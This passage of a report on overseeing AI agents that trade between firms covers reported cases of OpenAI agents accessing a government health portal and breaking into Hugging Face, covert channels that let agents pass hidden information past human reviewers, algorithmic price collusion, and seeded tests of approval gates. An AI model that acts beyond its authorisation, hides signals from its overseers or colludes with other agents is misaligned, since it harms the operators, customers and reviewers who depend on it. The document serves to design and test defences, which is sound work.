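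Senior officials learned of the access 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to discover it and another 30 to report it, and the government then took nine days to tell senior officials. The damage was small. OpenAI found that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The same delay after a more serious breach could have led to far more harm.

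OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing the government. He now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The government could have begun checking its logs in August if OpenAI had given it just the portal's name and the date.

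OpenAI also chose a poor address for its email, an inbox where the public reports security flaws and which staff check once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began to verify it on Monday. Antena 3 reports that OpenAI's staff had used AI to draft parts of the email, but that people checked the final version and sent it. A human gate on the email would therefore have made no difference.

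In the Hugging Face case, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave but didn't know they had reached Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same attack.

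OpenAI has since become faster at reporting incidents. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that, according to Kwon, live monitoring had allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

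In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare case. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 but hasn't set a reporting deadline.

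A and B can agree in advance, in their standing agreement, how to report incidents. Each firm could name two people to receive incident notices by both telephone and email. A would have to notify B within 24 hours of suspecting that its agent had entered B's systems or made an unauthorised commitment. It would also have to say what the agent might have reached, when, and whether anything was still running. If nobody at B confirmed receipt within two hours, A would contact the second person. The firms should test the arrangement once or twice a year, because people change jobs and inboxes fall out of use.

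A may still hesitate, because an early notice gives B grounds for a claim before A knows whether it did anything wrong. Australia may give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A and B could similarly agree that a prompt notice doesn't count as an admission of fault.

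## How agents can carry hidden information between operators

A covert channel is a way of passing information through something that isn't meant to carry it, or isn't authorised to. A message can pass through A's gateway with valid approval from A's purchasing manager and still reveal to B something she never meant to disclose. If agents move to a chat window that A doesn't govern, A can block it, but A can't block a channel it needs, such as an order form or a question about delivery.

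### Lampson's confinement problem

The term comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who gives private data to a program belonging to someone else. Confining the program means preventing it from passing the data to anyone but the customer. Lampson noted that when a program does its job badly, the wrong results are evidence of the failure, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

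The program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, for instance, and the program could hide data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Eliminating the leak takes more drastic measures. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and kept the word "covert" for effects that nobody intends as communication, such as a program's load on the computer. The broader definition covers both. Agents' messages are mostly like the bill, in that they are legitimate communication that can also carry hidden data.

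Lampson's remedy is masking, in which the customer decides what goes into every channel. The customer calculates the bill and the owner accepts or rejects it, as with a purchase order. If masking takes too many resources, the customer can allow some leakage but limit how much.

A's purchasing agent is in much the same position as Lampson's program. It knows A's stock levels, deadlines and the highest price A will pay, and it has to write to B. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that a purchasing agent may need such information to bargain well, so A has to check what the agent sends rather than deny it access.

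### Who wants the information to pass

How much a gate can do depends on who, if anyone, wants the information to get through.

Sometimes the operators themselves want their agents to carry hidden information. Suppose operators B and D compete to sell pumps but also buy parts from each other, so their agents exchange messages every week. Their managers want to keep pump prices high without writing anything down. They could have the agents signal planned prices through details in the parts orders, and blame the software if anyone noticed.

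A two-sided gate fails here because both reviewers take part in the scheme or answer to people who do. The people colluding may not need the agents. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* observes that a malicious user with high clearance can betray secrets without a covert channel. Likewise, a corrupt purchasing manager at A could telephone B and reveal the highest price A will pay.

The gate still makes the scheme harder to deny, because it records who approved each order. B could also appoint a reviewer from outside the sales department, such as a compliance lawyer, who would have no reason to protect the scheme. But she would see only ordinary orders for parts.

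In other cases, an agent leaks information or coordinates with another agent without being told to. A gate is more useful here because the reviewers want to catch the problem. A's manager can delete a sentence about A's deadline or refuse to send an attachment. She is much less likely to notice a signal that depends on which of several harmless messages the agent chose.

A shared supplier can also combine competitors' information. If B and D rent their sales agents from the same software company, its system might use both firms' orders and stock to recommend prices to each. B and D never exchange a message, so a gate between them would not catch this. Each firm needs a person to decide whether to share its data with the supplier before it signs the contract and connects its systems.

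### Why reading every message is not enough

Suppose A's agent asks B for delivery on 18 March. Seven other dates would suit A just as well, and the agent could word the request in four ways that mean the same thing. That makes 8 × 4 = 32 possible messages, all true, and A's manager would approve any of them. But if B's agent can interpret the choice, A's agent can use it to send information hidden from the manager.

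For a message that leaves the agent free choices with *n*₁, *n*₂, … acceptable options, the most it can carry in this way is:

bits per message = log₂ *n*₁ + log₂ *n*₂ + …

A choice among eight dates carries 3 bits and a choice among four wordings carries 2, so this message can carry 5 bits. Two such messages can carry 10, enough to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. Suppose B already expects A's reserve price, the most A would pay, to be between $600 and $700 a pump. Ten bits would narrow it to within 10 cents. If B then raised its price from $625 to $690, A would pay $26,000 more for the 400 pumps.

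The formula gives an upper limit, because both agents have to attach the same meaning to each choice and may do so unreliably. But *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that agents told not to disclose a value still conveyed it through messages that a monitor had screened.

More careful reading doesn't solve this, because the manager sees the date her agent chose but not the date it would have chosen if A's highest price had been different. A second reviewer at B has the same difficulty. Reid and colleagues add that agents can also signal through the topics they emphasise or the size and timing of their bids, so a monitor that checks only the text would miss some signals.

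### What a fixed form removes

A can reduce the capacity by giving its agent fewer choices. The table shows the effect on one counter-offer, assuming the agent could otherwise choose each item freely.

| Choice | Free message | Bits | Strict form | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 versions | 2 | One fixed text | 0 |
| Delivery date | 8 dates | 3 | A's software sets the date | 0 |
| Time of reply | 8 hourly slots | 3 | All replies leave at 17:00 | 0 |
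| Price | 5,000 values, from $550.00 to $599.99 | 12.3 | 10 values, in steps of $5 | 3.3 |
| Total | | 20.3 | | 3.3 |

The price accounts for most of the capacity for hidden information. A can round the price but can't set it in advance, because the agents are supposed to bargain over it. Rounding can also cost A money. If B would have accepted $591 but A has to round up to $595, A pays an extra $1,600 for 400 pumps.

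A's software could pick one of the eight dates at random. The date would then reveal nothing about A's highest price, even if the agent tried to use it to signal that price. This is a form of Lampson's masking, since A's software controls what goes into the channel. It works only when A doesn't mind which date it gets.

A strict form also excludes details B needs, such as that the pumps must fit through a narrow door. A could allow free text in a separate note and hold every note for the manager to review. The notes could still carry some hidden information, but far fewer messages would contain free text.

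*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that applies similar limits. A gateway checks every field against a fixed schema, pads messages to hide their true length and controls when they go out. These measures are meant to reduce the capacity for hidden information, but some always remains because an agent can still choose whether to send a message. The paper describes an architecture and doesn't show how much the measures would reduce that capacity in practice.

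The amount of hidden information agents can send depends on the number of messages as well as the form. Three counter-offers on the strict form could carry almost 10 bits, about as much as the two free messages about delivery. The total is somewhat lower if each offer must exceed the last. A should therefore also limit how many rounds its agent may bargain before the manager takes over.

### When one bit is enough

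A limit on bits protects A's highest price fairly well. With 3 bits in total, B could narrow a price between $600 and $700 only to a $12.50 range. But one bit is enough to reveal whether A has another supplier who can deliver by the end of March. If A doesn't, B may be able to charge an extra $50 a pump, or $20,000 for the order.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, makes this argument in general terms. An ordinary program that leaks has no reason to pick the most damaging fact. An agent that can reason about the consequences may use whatever capacity is left for exactly that fact, so a small leak can do great harm. Limiting capacity limits the harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

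- The sender isn't strategic, meaning that it doesn't choose what to leak according to its effects.
- The two agents don't share enough background for both to single out the damaging fact.
- The capacity left is smaller than the information in that fact.

For the yes-or-no question, A can't rely on the last condition, because any working channel can carry about one bit over a few messages. The other two conditions are hard to verify when the agents are language models trained on much of the same text. Schroeder de Witt's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often agents behave this way, but A should still rank its secrets by both their size and the damage a leak could cause.

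The safest way for A to protect D's confidential quote is to give the agent that writes to B only a target price. The agent may then bargain less well, for example by walking away from A's only supplier, so its final refusal should go to the manager.

A can also label the fact and have its software copy the label to everything derived from it, a method called information-flow control. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, identifies this as the only method it reviewed that covers both leaks pieced together from several steps and leaks that build up across sessions. Like the rule about confidential quotes, though, it would hold many harmless messages, because the label applies to everything the agent writes after reading the secret.

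### Offers that reveal a limit

An agent can also give away a secret just by bargaining predictably. Suppose B asks for $680 and A's agent replies with $600, then $620, $630 and $635. Each increase is half the one before, so B can guess that A won't go much above $640. No single offer reveals the limit, and A's manager might approve all four without seeing the pattern. She would be more likely to notice it if each approval request showed all the offers so far.

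*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) calls this kind of leak a side channel and notes that encrypting the agent's private data doesn't prevent it. The paper proposes adding controlled randomness to the agent's offers so that they satisfy differential privacy. In its standard form, applied to two possible limits, this requires:

P(offers | limit $640) ≤ e^ε × P(offers | limit $660) + δ

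The same must hold with the two limits swapped. P is the probability that the agent makes a particular series of offers, and ε and δ are small numbers that A chooses. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no series is more than about 11% more likely under one limit than under the other, so B learns little about the limit from watching the offers.

The protection weakens as A reuses the same limit. Over ten negotiations, ε can add up to 1, and a series of offers can then be up to 2.7 times as likely under one limit as under another. Randomness also wastes money when it makes the agent offer too much, and time when it makes the agent offer too little. The paper includes a proof that its method keeps the negotiation useful, but A would have to check whether the proof's assumptions fit the way its suppliers bargain. The method protects only an agent that follows it, and it does not prevent a separate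 signal in the wording.

### Collusion with and without an agreement

A and B have opposed interests over the price, so a leak between them usually hurts one of them. But when competing sellers exchange information, it may benefit both and harm their customers.

In explicit collusion, sellers communicate and agree to keep prices up, and using agents to do so doesn't make it lawful. Clark and Ershov (2023) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that competition authorities and economic organisations have concluded that existing law already covers companies that agree to collude through pricing algorithms. Reid and colleagues consider open discussion between agents the easiest form of collusion to detect, since it appears in the agents' logs. They warn against training agents to avoid that signal, because the agents may learn to coordinate less visibly instead.

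In tacit collusion, sellers reach high prices without an agreement, by watching and responding to each other. Suppose B and D each sell 100 pumps a week at $625, and each pump costs $500 to make. If B cuts its price to $600 and takes all of D's customers, its weekly profit rises from $12,500 to $20,000. Once D matches the cut, each earns $10,000 a week.

If D takes four weeks to respond to B's price cut, B gains $30,000 first, which makes up for 12 weeks of lower profit. If D's agent responds within one hour of a 40-hour week, B gains less than $190 and loses it again in three hours. B's agent could learn from experience that cutting prices doesn't pay. Nobody at either firm has to intend that result, and no message has to pass between the firms.

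A gate at B can't do much about this. Even if B's sales manager must approve every price, each decision to match D looks sensible on its own, and she has little reason to object because B benefits from the high prices.

Clark and Ershov explain that a company that adopts pricing software on its own, without communicating with its competitors, would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. Authorities look for communication because high prices alone don't prove collusion. If the price of steel rises, for example, B and D may both charge more without coordinating. Authorities can examine a pricing program's rules or run it in simulated markets to see whether it punishes price cuts, which they can't do with a human seller. This is harder with language models, because their pricing behaviour isn't written down as a rule.

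### What happened to German petrol prices

The best-known evidence that pricing software can reduce competition in a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stations there must report every price change to a government unit in real time, which gave researchers detailed data and let pricing software easily track competitors' prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues couldn't observe which stations used such software, so in the January 2021 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. Most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

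Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as better management. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Their measure of profitability was the margin, the difference between the retail and the wholesale price. The estimates changed as they revised the paper:

| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
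|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% | 28%, in markets with two stations |
| January 2021 | About 9% | About 38%, in markets with two stations |
| Accepted version, as Clark and Ershov summarise it (2023) | About 15% | Almost 40%, in markets with two or three stations |

The 2020 figures come from an abstract listed under Assad. Reid and colleagues give about 36% for the small markets. People quoting the study should therefore say which version they mean. The 2023 figures are closest to the published paper.

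The published version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still reports that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. If the software had just predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors.

The timing also fits tacit collusion. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted. The stations became no more likely to follow a rival's price rise, but more likely to match a price cut at once, which makes undercutting pointless, as in the pump example.

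The study can't show that every pair of stations reached this result independently. Clark and Ershov say they don't know which algorithm each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so some competitors may have shared a system. The researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. The software wasn't based on language models, but Reid and colleagues report that language-model agents have reached similarly high prices in simulations.

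### Competitors that share pricing software

A supplier shared by competitors can collect private data from all of them and use it to advise each one, so they may not need to learn from each other's public prices. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub.

The main American cases concern RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. The department alleged that landlords shared confidential data with RealPage, which also used it to price their competitors' apartments. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the department holds that it doesn't need evidence of direct communication between competitors.

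RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025 without admitting liability. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that RealPage may not market algorithms that use competitively sensitive data less than a year old or related to active leases. A court-appointed monitor supervises the company. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

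Renters have settled too. Strupp reported in November 2026 that a federal court had approved their agreements (*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

Several states are still pursuing RealPage:

- The North Carolina court refused to dismiss state enforcers' claims despite the federal settlement, according to Perlman (2026), in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*.
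- New Jersey may proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords it sued, though the judge dismissed some of its claims, according to Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*.
- The District of Columbia no longer has a trial date. A judge cancelled the one set for 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

These settlements and early rulings don't decide whether the software unlawfully raised rents. Mondaq describes a growing disagreement between two federal appeals courts over common pricing platforms, after the Third Circuit revived claims against Atlantic City casino hotels. California, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on algorithmic pricing, and New Jersey followed in 2026.

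In the New Jersey ruling, the judge let the case continue because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. If B's sales manager really decides each price, B has a better answer to that allegation. But her review doesn't remove D's private data from the recommendation she reads, and she can't tell whether "$640" reflects the cost of steel or D's order book.

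B should therefore require approval from a manager and a lawyer before it connects its systems to the supplier. They should find out whether the supplier uses competitors' private data, and the contract should forbid it. Any later change to what B sends should also need approval. Lampson's rules would go further, since a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, which rules out a pricing system that learns from all its customers.

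Using software from a different supplier isn't always enough. The proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, a RealPage customer, also covers pricing tools that Willow Bridge owns. These tools may not use private data from a third party, or even from another Willow Bridge property.

### Defences outside the gate

An operator can pass its agent's messages through a second model that rewrites them before they are sent. Reid and colleagues recommend rewording mainly to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents, but it can also disrupt signals hidden in the choice of words. Signals hidden in dates and prices would survive, because the rewrite has to keep those the same to preserve the deal. Signals in what the first agent chose to mention or emphasise may survive too. The manager should approve the rewritten text, because rewording can change the terms, for example from "unloaded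 by 31 March" to "shipped by the end of March".

Signed records at both firms prove which messages the firms exchanged, but not what B's agent inferred from them. The firms can still use the records to find patterns later. A could compare the delivery dates its agent requested in 200 past negotiations with the highest price A had set for each. If early dates went with high limits, A would have reason to investigate, although the explanation could be innocent, since A may pay more when it needs pumps sooner. B couldn't make this comparison because it doesn't know A's limits, so each firm has to check its own agent.

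Signatures can also hinder an investigation. Schroeder de Witt notes that an overseer might want to pose as another agent to test for a hidden channel. If agents can verify each other's identity, they can recognise the impostor.

Some patterns are visible only across a whole market. Reid and colleagues suggest that an online marketplace watch for prices that move together and bids that reinforce each other, and suspend trading if necessary. For B and D, the marketplace would have to check whether shared costs explain the pattern before accusing anyone. It would also hold private data from both sellers, and must keep that data away from any pricing service it offers. Otherwise, the marketplace could itself help the sellers coordinate.

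A German measure replaced seven or eight daily increases in petrol prices with a single, predictable one at midday. Researchers at ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) examined about 15,000 stations for two weeks before and after the change, and found that profit margins had risen significantly. The period was short, and other things may have changed at the same time. The result is still a warning that a limit that helps A contain a leak could make competitors easier to predict if a whole market adopted it.

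Liability matters most when the operators benefit from the hidden exchange. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion usually profits the firms whose agents take part, so voluntary controls are weak. They recommend that the marketplace's rules make the controls mandatory for everyone. A firm that has to pay for what its agent does, whether or not anyone told the agent to do it, also has a reason to look for signals it would otherwise prefer not to find.

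According to Clark and Ershov, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two possible legal changes in 2018 in case evidence of harm emerged. The first would require companies that break competition law to prove that their algorithms didn't contribute, which would help when only the company has the relevant logs. The second would extend the law to outside specialists who supply the algorithms, including a supplier that combines B's and D's data, even if neither firm knew.

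Liability is harder to apply to tacit collusion, because a court would have to say what B should have done differently, and it can't expect B to ignore D's public prices. The court could more reasonably require B to test its agent before use, keep the agent's logs and stop using the agent if the tests showed that it punished every price cut.

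## How to test whether a gate works

Suppose A's purchasing manager has answered 50 approval requests a day for a year and refused 3% of them. A can't tell from this record how many bad orders she approved, because nobody has checked the orders that went through. To find out, A has to place some requests that it already knows are bad among the real ones it sends her. Each of these known-bad requests is called a seeded test.

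### Building and running a seeded test

Somebody outside the purchasing department, such as an internal auditor, should run the test:

1. Choose faults that A has suffered or has reason to fear, such as the wrong metal or an order for a cancelled project.
2. Copy a real past order and change one thing. For example, B's attached offer specifies cast iron while the agent's summary still says stainless steel.
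3. Make a clean twin of each bad request, without the fault, and send it some weeks before or after. The twins show how often the manager refuses sound orders.
4. Ask a second expert to confirm that each bad request really is bad, and that the manager could discover this from what she can see or look up.
5. Mark each test in the ordering system, where the manager can't see the mark, so that nothing goes to B even if she approves it.
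6. Send the tests through the usual channel at random times, including busy afternoons, at a rate of perhaps one in 50 requests.
7. Record each decision and her reason for it, then tell her which requests were tests.

Checking the test cases need not take long. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of an AI auditor that used 12 defective pieces of work and a defect-free version of each. The expert who checked them spent about five minutes on each pair.

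A catch should mean that the manager refused or corrected the order because of the planted fault. If she refuses the cast-iron pumps because the price looks high, she has stopped the order but not found the fault. Doubting the order without refusing or correcting it doesn't count either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases without one.

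The auditor then gives the same requests to another experienced buyer, who has an hour for each and knows that some are bad. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) likewise gave every group of people in its study the same corrupted research paper, written by an AI agent, so no group had harder errors to find.

Suppose the careful buyer catches 18 of 20 bad requests, and the manager catches nine of those 18 and no others. Neither caught the remaining two, so those requests probably leave out something a reviewer needs. A reviewer with enough time can find the faults in the nine that only the buyer caught, so A should look at the manager's workload and attention. A can narrow down the cause by checking the log to see whether she opened B's offer. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers sometimes missed a planted defect even when their own checks had produced evidence that could have revealed it.

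This procedure tests only the reviewer. To test the whole gate, the auditor has to plant the faults earlier, among the actions that A's agents propose. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, recommend measuring the share of planted faults that get past both the automated monitors and the people behind them. If the auditor plants 100 faults, A's software escalates 70, and the manager catches 35 of those, the whole gate misses 65%.

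### What 20 catches out of 20 prove

Suppose the manager catches all 20 seeded faults. If her true miss rate is *m*, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)²⁰. The highest miss rate that A can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time. For *k* tests without a miss:

(1 − *m*)ᵏ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

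| Tests, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies the same formula to checks of AI-written drafts and gives a shortcut. The number of tests needed is three divided by the miss rate you want to rule out, so ruling out a 1% miss rate takes about 300 tests.

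At one test a day, 299 tests take 60 working weeks. By then A may have changed its agent, its suppliers or its manager. A single miss raises the number of tests needed from 299 to 473. If the manager misses three of 20 tests, her true miss rate could be as high as 34%.

Exposing a poor gate takes far fewer tests than proving a miss rate below 1%. A manager who misses 30% of faults has less than one chance in 1,000 of catching every fault in 20 tests. A should start with 20 tests and fix any problems they reveal before trying to prove that the miss rate is below 1%.

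A can reach 299 sooner by pooling the results of several managers, but the average could hide one manager who misses most faults. Using twenty copies of the cast-iron trick won't work either, because once the manager has learned to check the metal, A learns almost nothing new from the remaining copies.

All these figures assume the test cases resemble real faults. Suppose the manager catches 90% of seeded faults, all of which she could find by reading the documents. Suppose also that 40% of A's real bad orders involve facts missing from the documents, such as the 150 pumps at the closed site, and she catches only 20% of those. Her true detection rate is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%, or 62%.

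How many errors reviewers catch also depends on how severe the errors are. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was wrong by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A test made up of glaring errors would therefore overstate how well the gate works.

Planted faults test only for problems that someone has thought of, so A should also have the careful buyer review a random sample of real orders without knowing what the manager decided. By the same formula, if all 100 approved orders in the sample are sound, up to 3% of the orders the manager approves could still be bad.

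### Five running measures

Seeded tests produce results slowly, so A also needs figures it can watch every week.

| Measure | How A calculates it | What a good-looking figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | How long each unanswered request has waited | One urgent order stuck among 49 new ones, or requests that expired and left the queue |
| Time per decision | Time between opening a request and answering it | A long time may mean that she went to lunch with the request open |
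| Refusal rate | Refusals divided by decisions | A low rate may mean good agents or an inattentive manager |
| Override rate | Decisions in which she changed the agent's proposal, divided by all decisions | Many changes may be trivial rewording |
| Seeded-error detection | Planted faults caught, divided by planted faults sent | The tests may be too easy, or she may recognise them |

Queue age also leaves out the time between the start of a review and the remedy. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours, and queue age would have included only the three minutes.

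Faster decisions aren't necessarily better or worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If A measured only decision times, it might conclude that the display had improved its gate.

The override rate is more useful when A breaks it down. Shahid and colleagues would let an organisation search its overrides by reason, model version and policy clause. If the manager keeps replacing the agent's decisions under one clause, that clause may be ambiguous. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the manager may have given up correcting it.

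The refusal rate means little until A knows how many faults the manager catches. Let *p* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones she refuses and *f* the share of sound ones she refuses by mistake. Then:

refusal rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Seeded tests give A an estimate of *d*, and the clean twins give it *f*, so A can work out *p*:

*p* = (refusal rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

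Suppose the manager refuses 3% of requests, or 30 in every 1,000, and *f*, the share of good requests she refuses, is 1%. If she catches 70% of bad requests, about 29 of the 1,000 are bad and nine get through. If she catches 14%, close to the rate in Anthropic's trial, about 154 are bad and 132 get through, even though the refusal rate is the same.

### Exercises that involve both firms

Neither firm can see inside the other's systems, so A and B need to test some things together.

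They could begin with a pump order that neither intends to fulfil. Their agreement should say that orders under a test account number bind nobody, because the agents could otherwise form a real contract. One organiser at each firm plants the faults:

- At A, a colleague tells the purchasing manager that 150 good pumps have turned up at a closed site, and leaves the stock record unchanged.
- At B, a colleague tells the sales manager that another customer has just reserved 300 pumps by telephone, and doesn't enter the reservation.
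- The organisers put cast iron in B's offer.
- They leave "delivery by 31 March" undefined.

The managers don't know it is an exercise, so the organisers should finish it within an afternoon and correct the false facts at once. Otherwise B might turn away a real customer. The organisers then check which faults each gate caught. They also ask both managers to write down, separately, where the pumps have to be on 31 March, and compare the answers to find any misunderstanding.

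In another exercise, the firms ask someone who took no part in a finished exchange to reconstruct it. Using only A's log, the reviewer tries to establish who proposed each term, who approved it and what reached the other side. The reviewer then tries again with both A's and B's logs. Suppose A's log shows that the manager approved the order at 11:30, but B's shows that it arrived at 11:27. Either the clocks were out of sync or the order went out before she approved it, and the reviewer would need both logs to notice the discrepancy.

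The firms can record how long the reconstruction takes and how many steps neither log explains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "observability debt" for missing records that delay a diagnosis, and suggests measuring how long the delay lasts and how many errors are attributed to the wrong cause. Before handing over its log, A should remove its highest price and other suppliers' quotes.

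The third exercise is an absence drill. A's manager stops answering at 13:00, and only the organisers know why. The drill shows whether the request reaches her deputy before B's offer lapses, whether the deputy has the authority and the login to approve $250,000, and what B's agent does when it gets no reply. The firms should repeat the drill with B's manager absent.

A flood of requests could have the same effect as an absent reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a team able to review 50 cases a week would need years to clear 5,000 alerts, although people would probably work faster in an emergency. An organization could simulate a smaller surge to see whether its urgent orders still reach a reviewer in time.

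### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded tests for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. The false weapons also keep screeners alert, because real ones are rare. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work if their detection rate is too low.

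Screeners typically spot 80% to 90% of the projected items, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. They asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of the test images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic because the item was oddly placed or no terrorist would have hidden it there. One image showed a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had added the item to loose things in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the item to a bag.

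Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would find. It is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who detect more projected items also do better in a certification test. A could likewise use its seeded tests to compare two reviewers or two versions of the approval request, even if the detection rates are too high. A should also hide its faults in full, complicated orders, which are more like bags than trays.

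The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through checkpoints with fake bombs and guns. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, compares tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by teams from headquarters. At checkpoints, the local teams reported higher detection rates in all three half-year periods, and the gap was larger than TSA's own standard allowed. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet the standard.

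Local screeners often had warning of tests. One screener told GAO that the testers always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during tests. A separate TSA inspection office ran better tests. It chose airports at random, tested several checkpoints at once and left before word could spread. It also decided in advance which results to exclude, so nobody could drop an embarrassing one later.

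TSA made less use of the results. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Aviation Security* (2016), found that TSA's national records of projection tests were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014. TSA later concluded that projection keeps screeners vigilant but doesn't show how to change their training. By September 2018, it had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses that its inspection office had submitted since 2015. Before A runs its first test, it should decide who must act on the results and by when.

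### Few results for AI agents

Far less evidence exists for agents. AI companies have let outsiders plant faults to test their automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

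These people review the companies' own internal agents. Anthropic's trial with hired testers is closer to a purchasing gate, because it included a planted bad request among ordinary ones. Nobody appears to have published a seeded test of a gate between two operators, let alone one with a reviewer on each side.

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that no single formula can show whether a checkpoint works. It calls for evidence on where people catch serious problems, where they change what an agent does, and where they only add delay. A and B would have to collect that evidence themselves.

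### Workload, suspicion and secrecy

If one request in 50 is a seeded test, testing adds about 2% to the manager's work. At ten minutes each, 299 tests take her about 50 hours, and the auditor needs more time to build them. Human review is already expensive. The Business Times piece cites a McKinsey finding that it made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Mitchell and colleagues consider comprehensive testing of multi-step agents unaffordable for most operators, but A can limit the expense by testing only the faults that would cost it most.

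Testing can also save money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 actions.

The manager may learn to recognise the tests, particularly if they all come from an unfamiliar supplier or arrive on Mondays. The auditor should vary them and exclude from the score any fault the manager has seen before. The manager will probably read more carefully just because she knows that tests exist. This is useful while the tests continue, but her scores are then weak evidence of how well the gate would work without them, so A should keep testing at a low rate.

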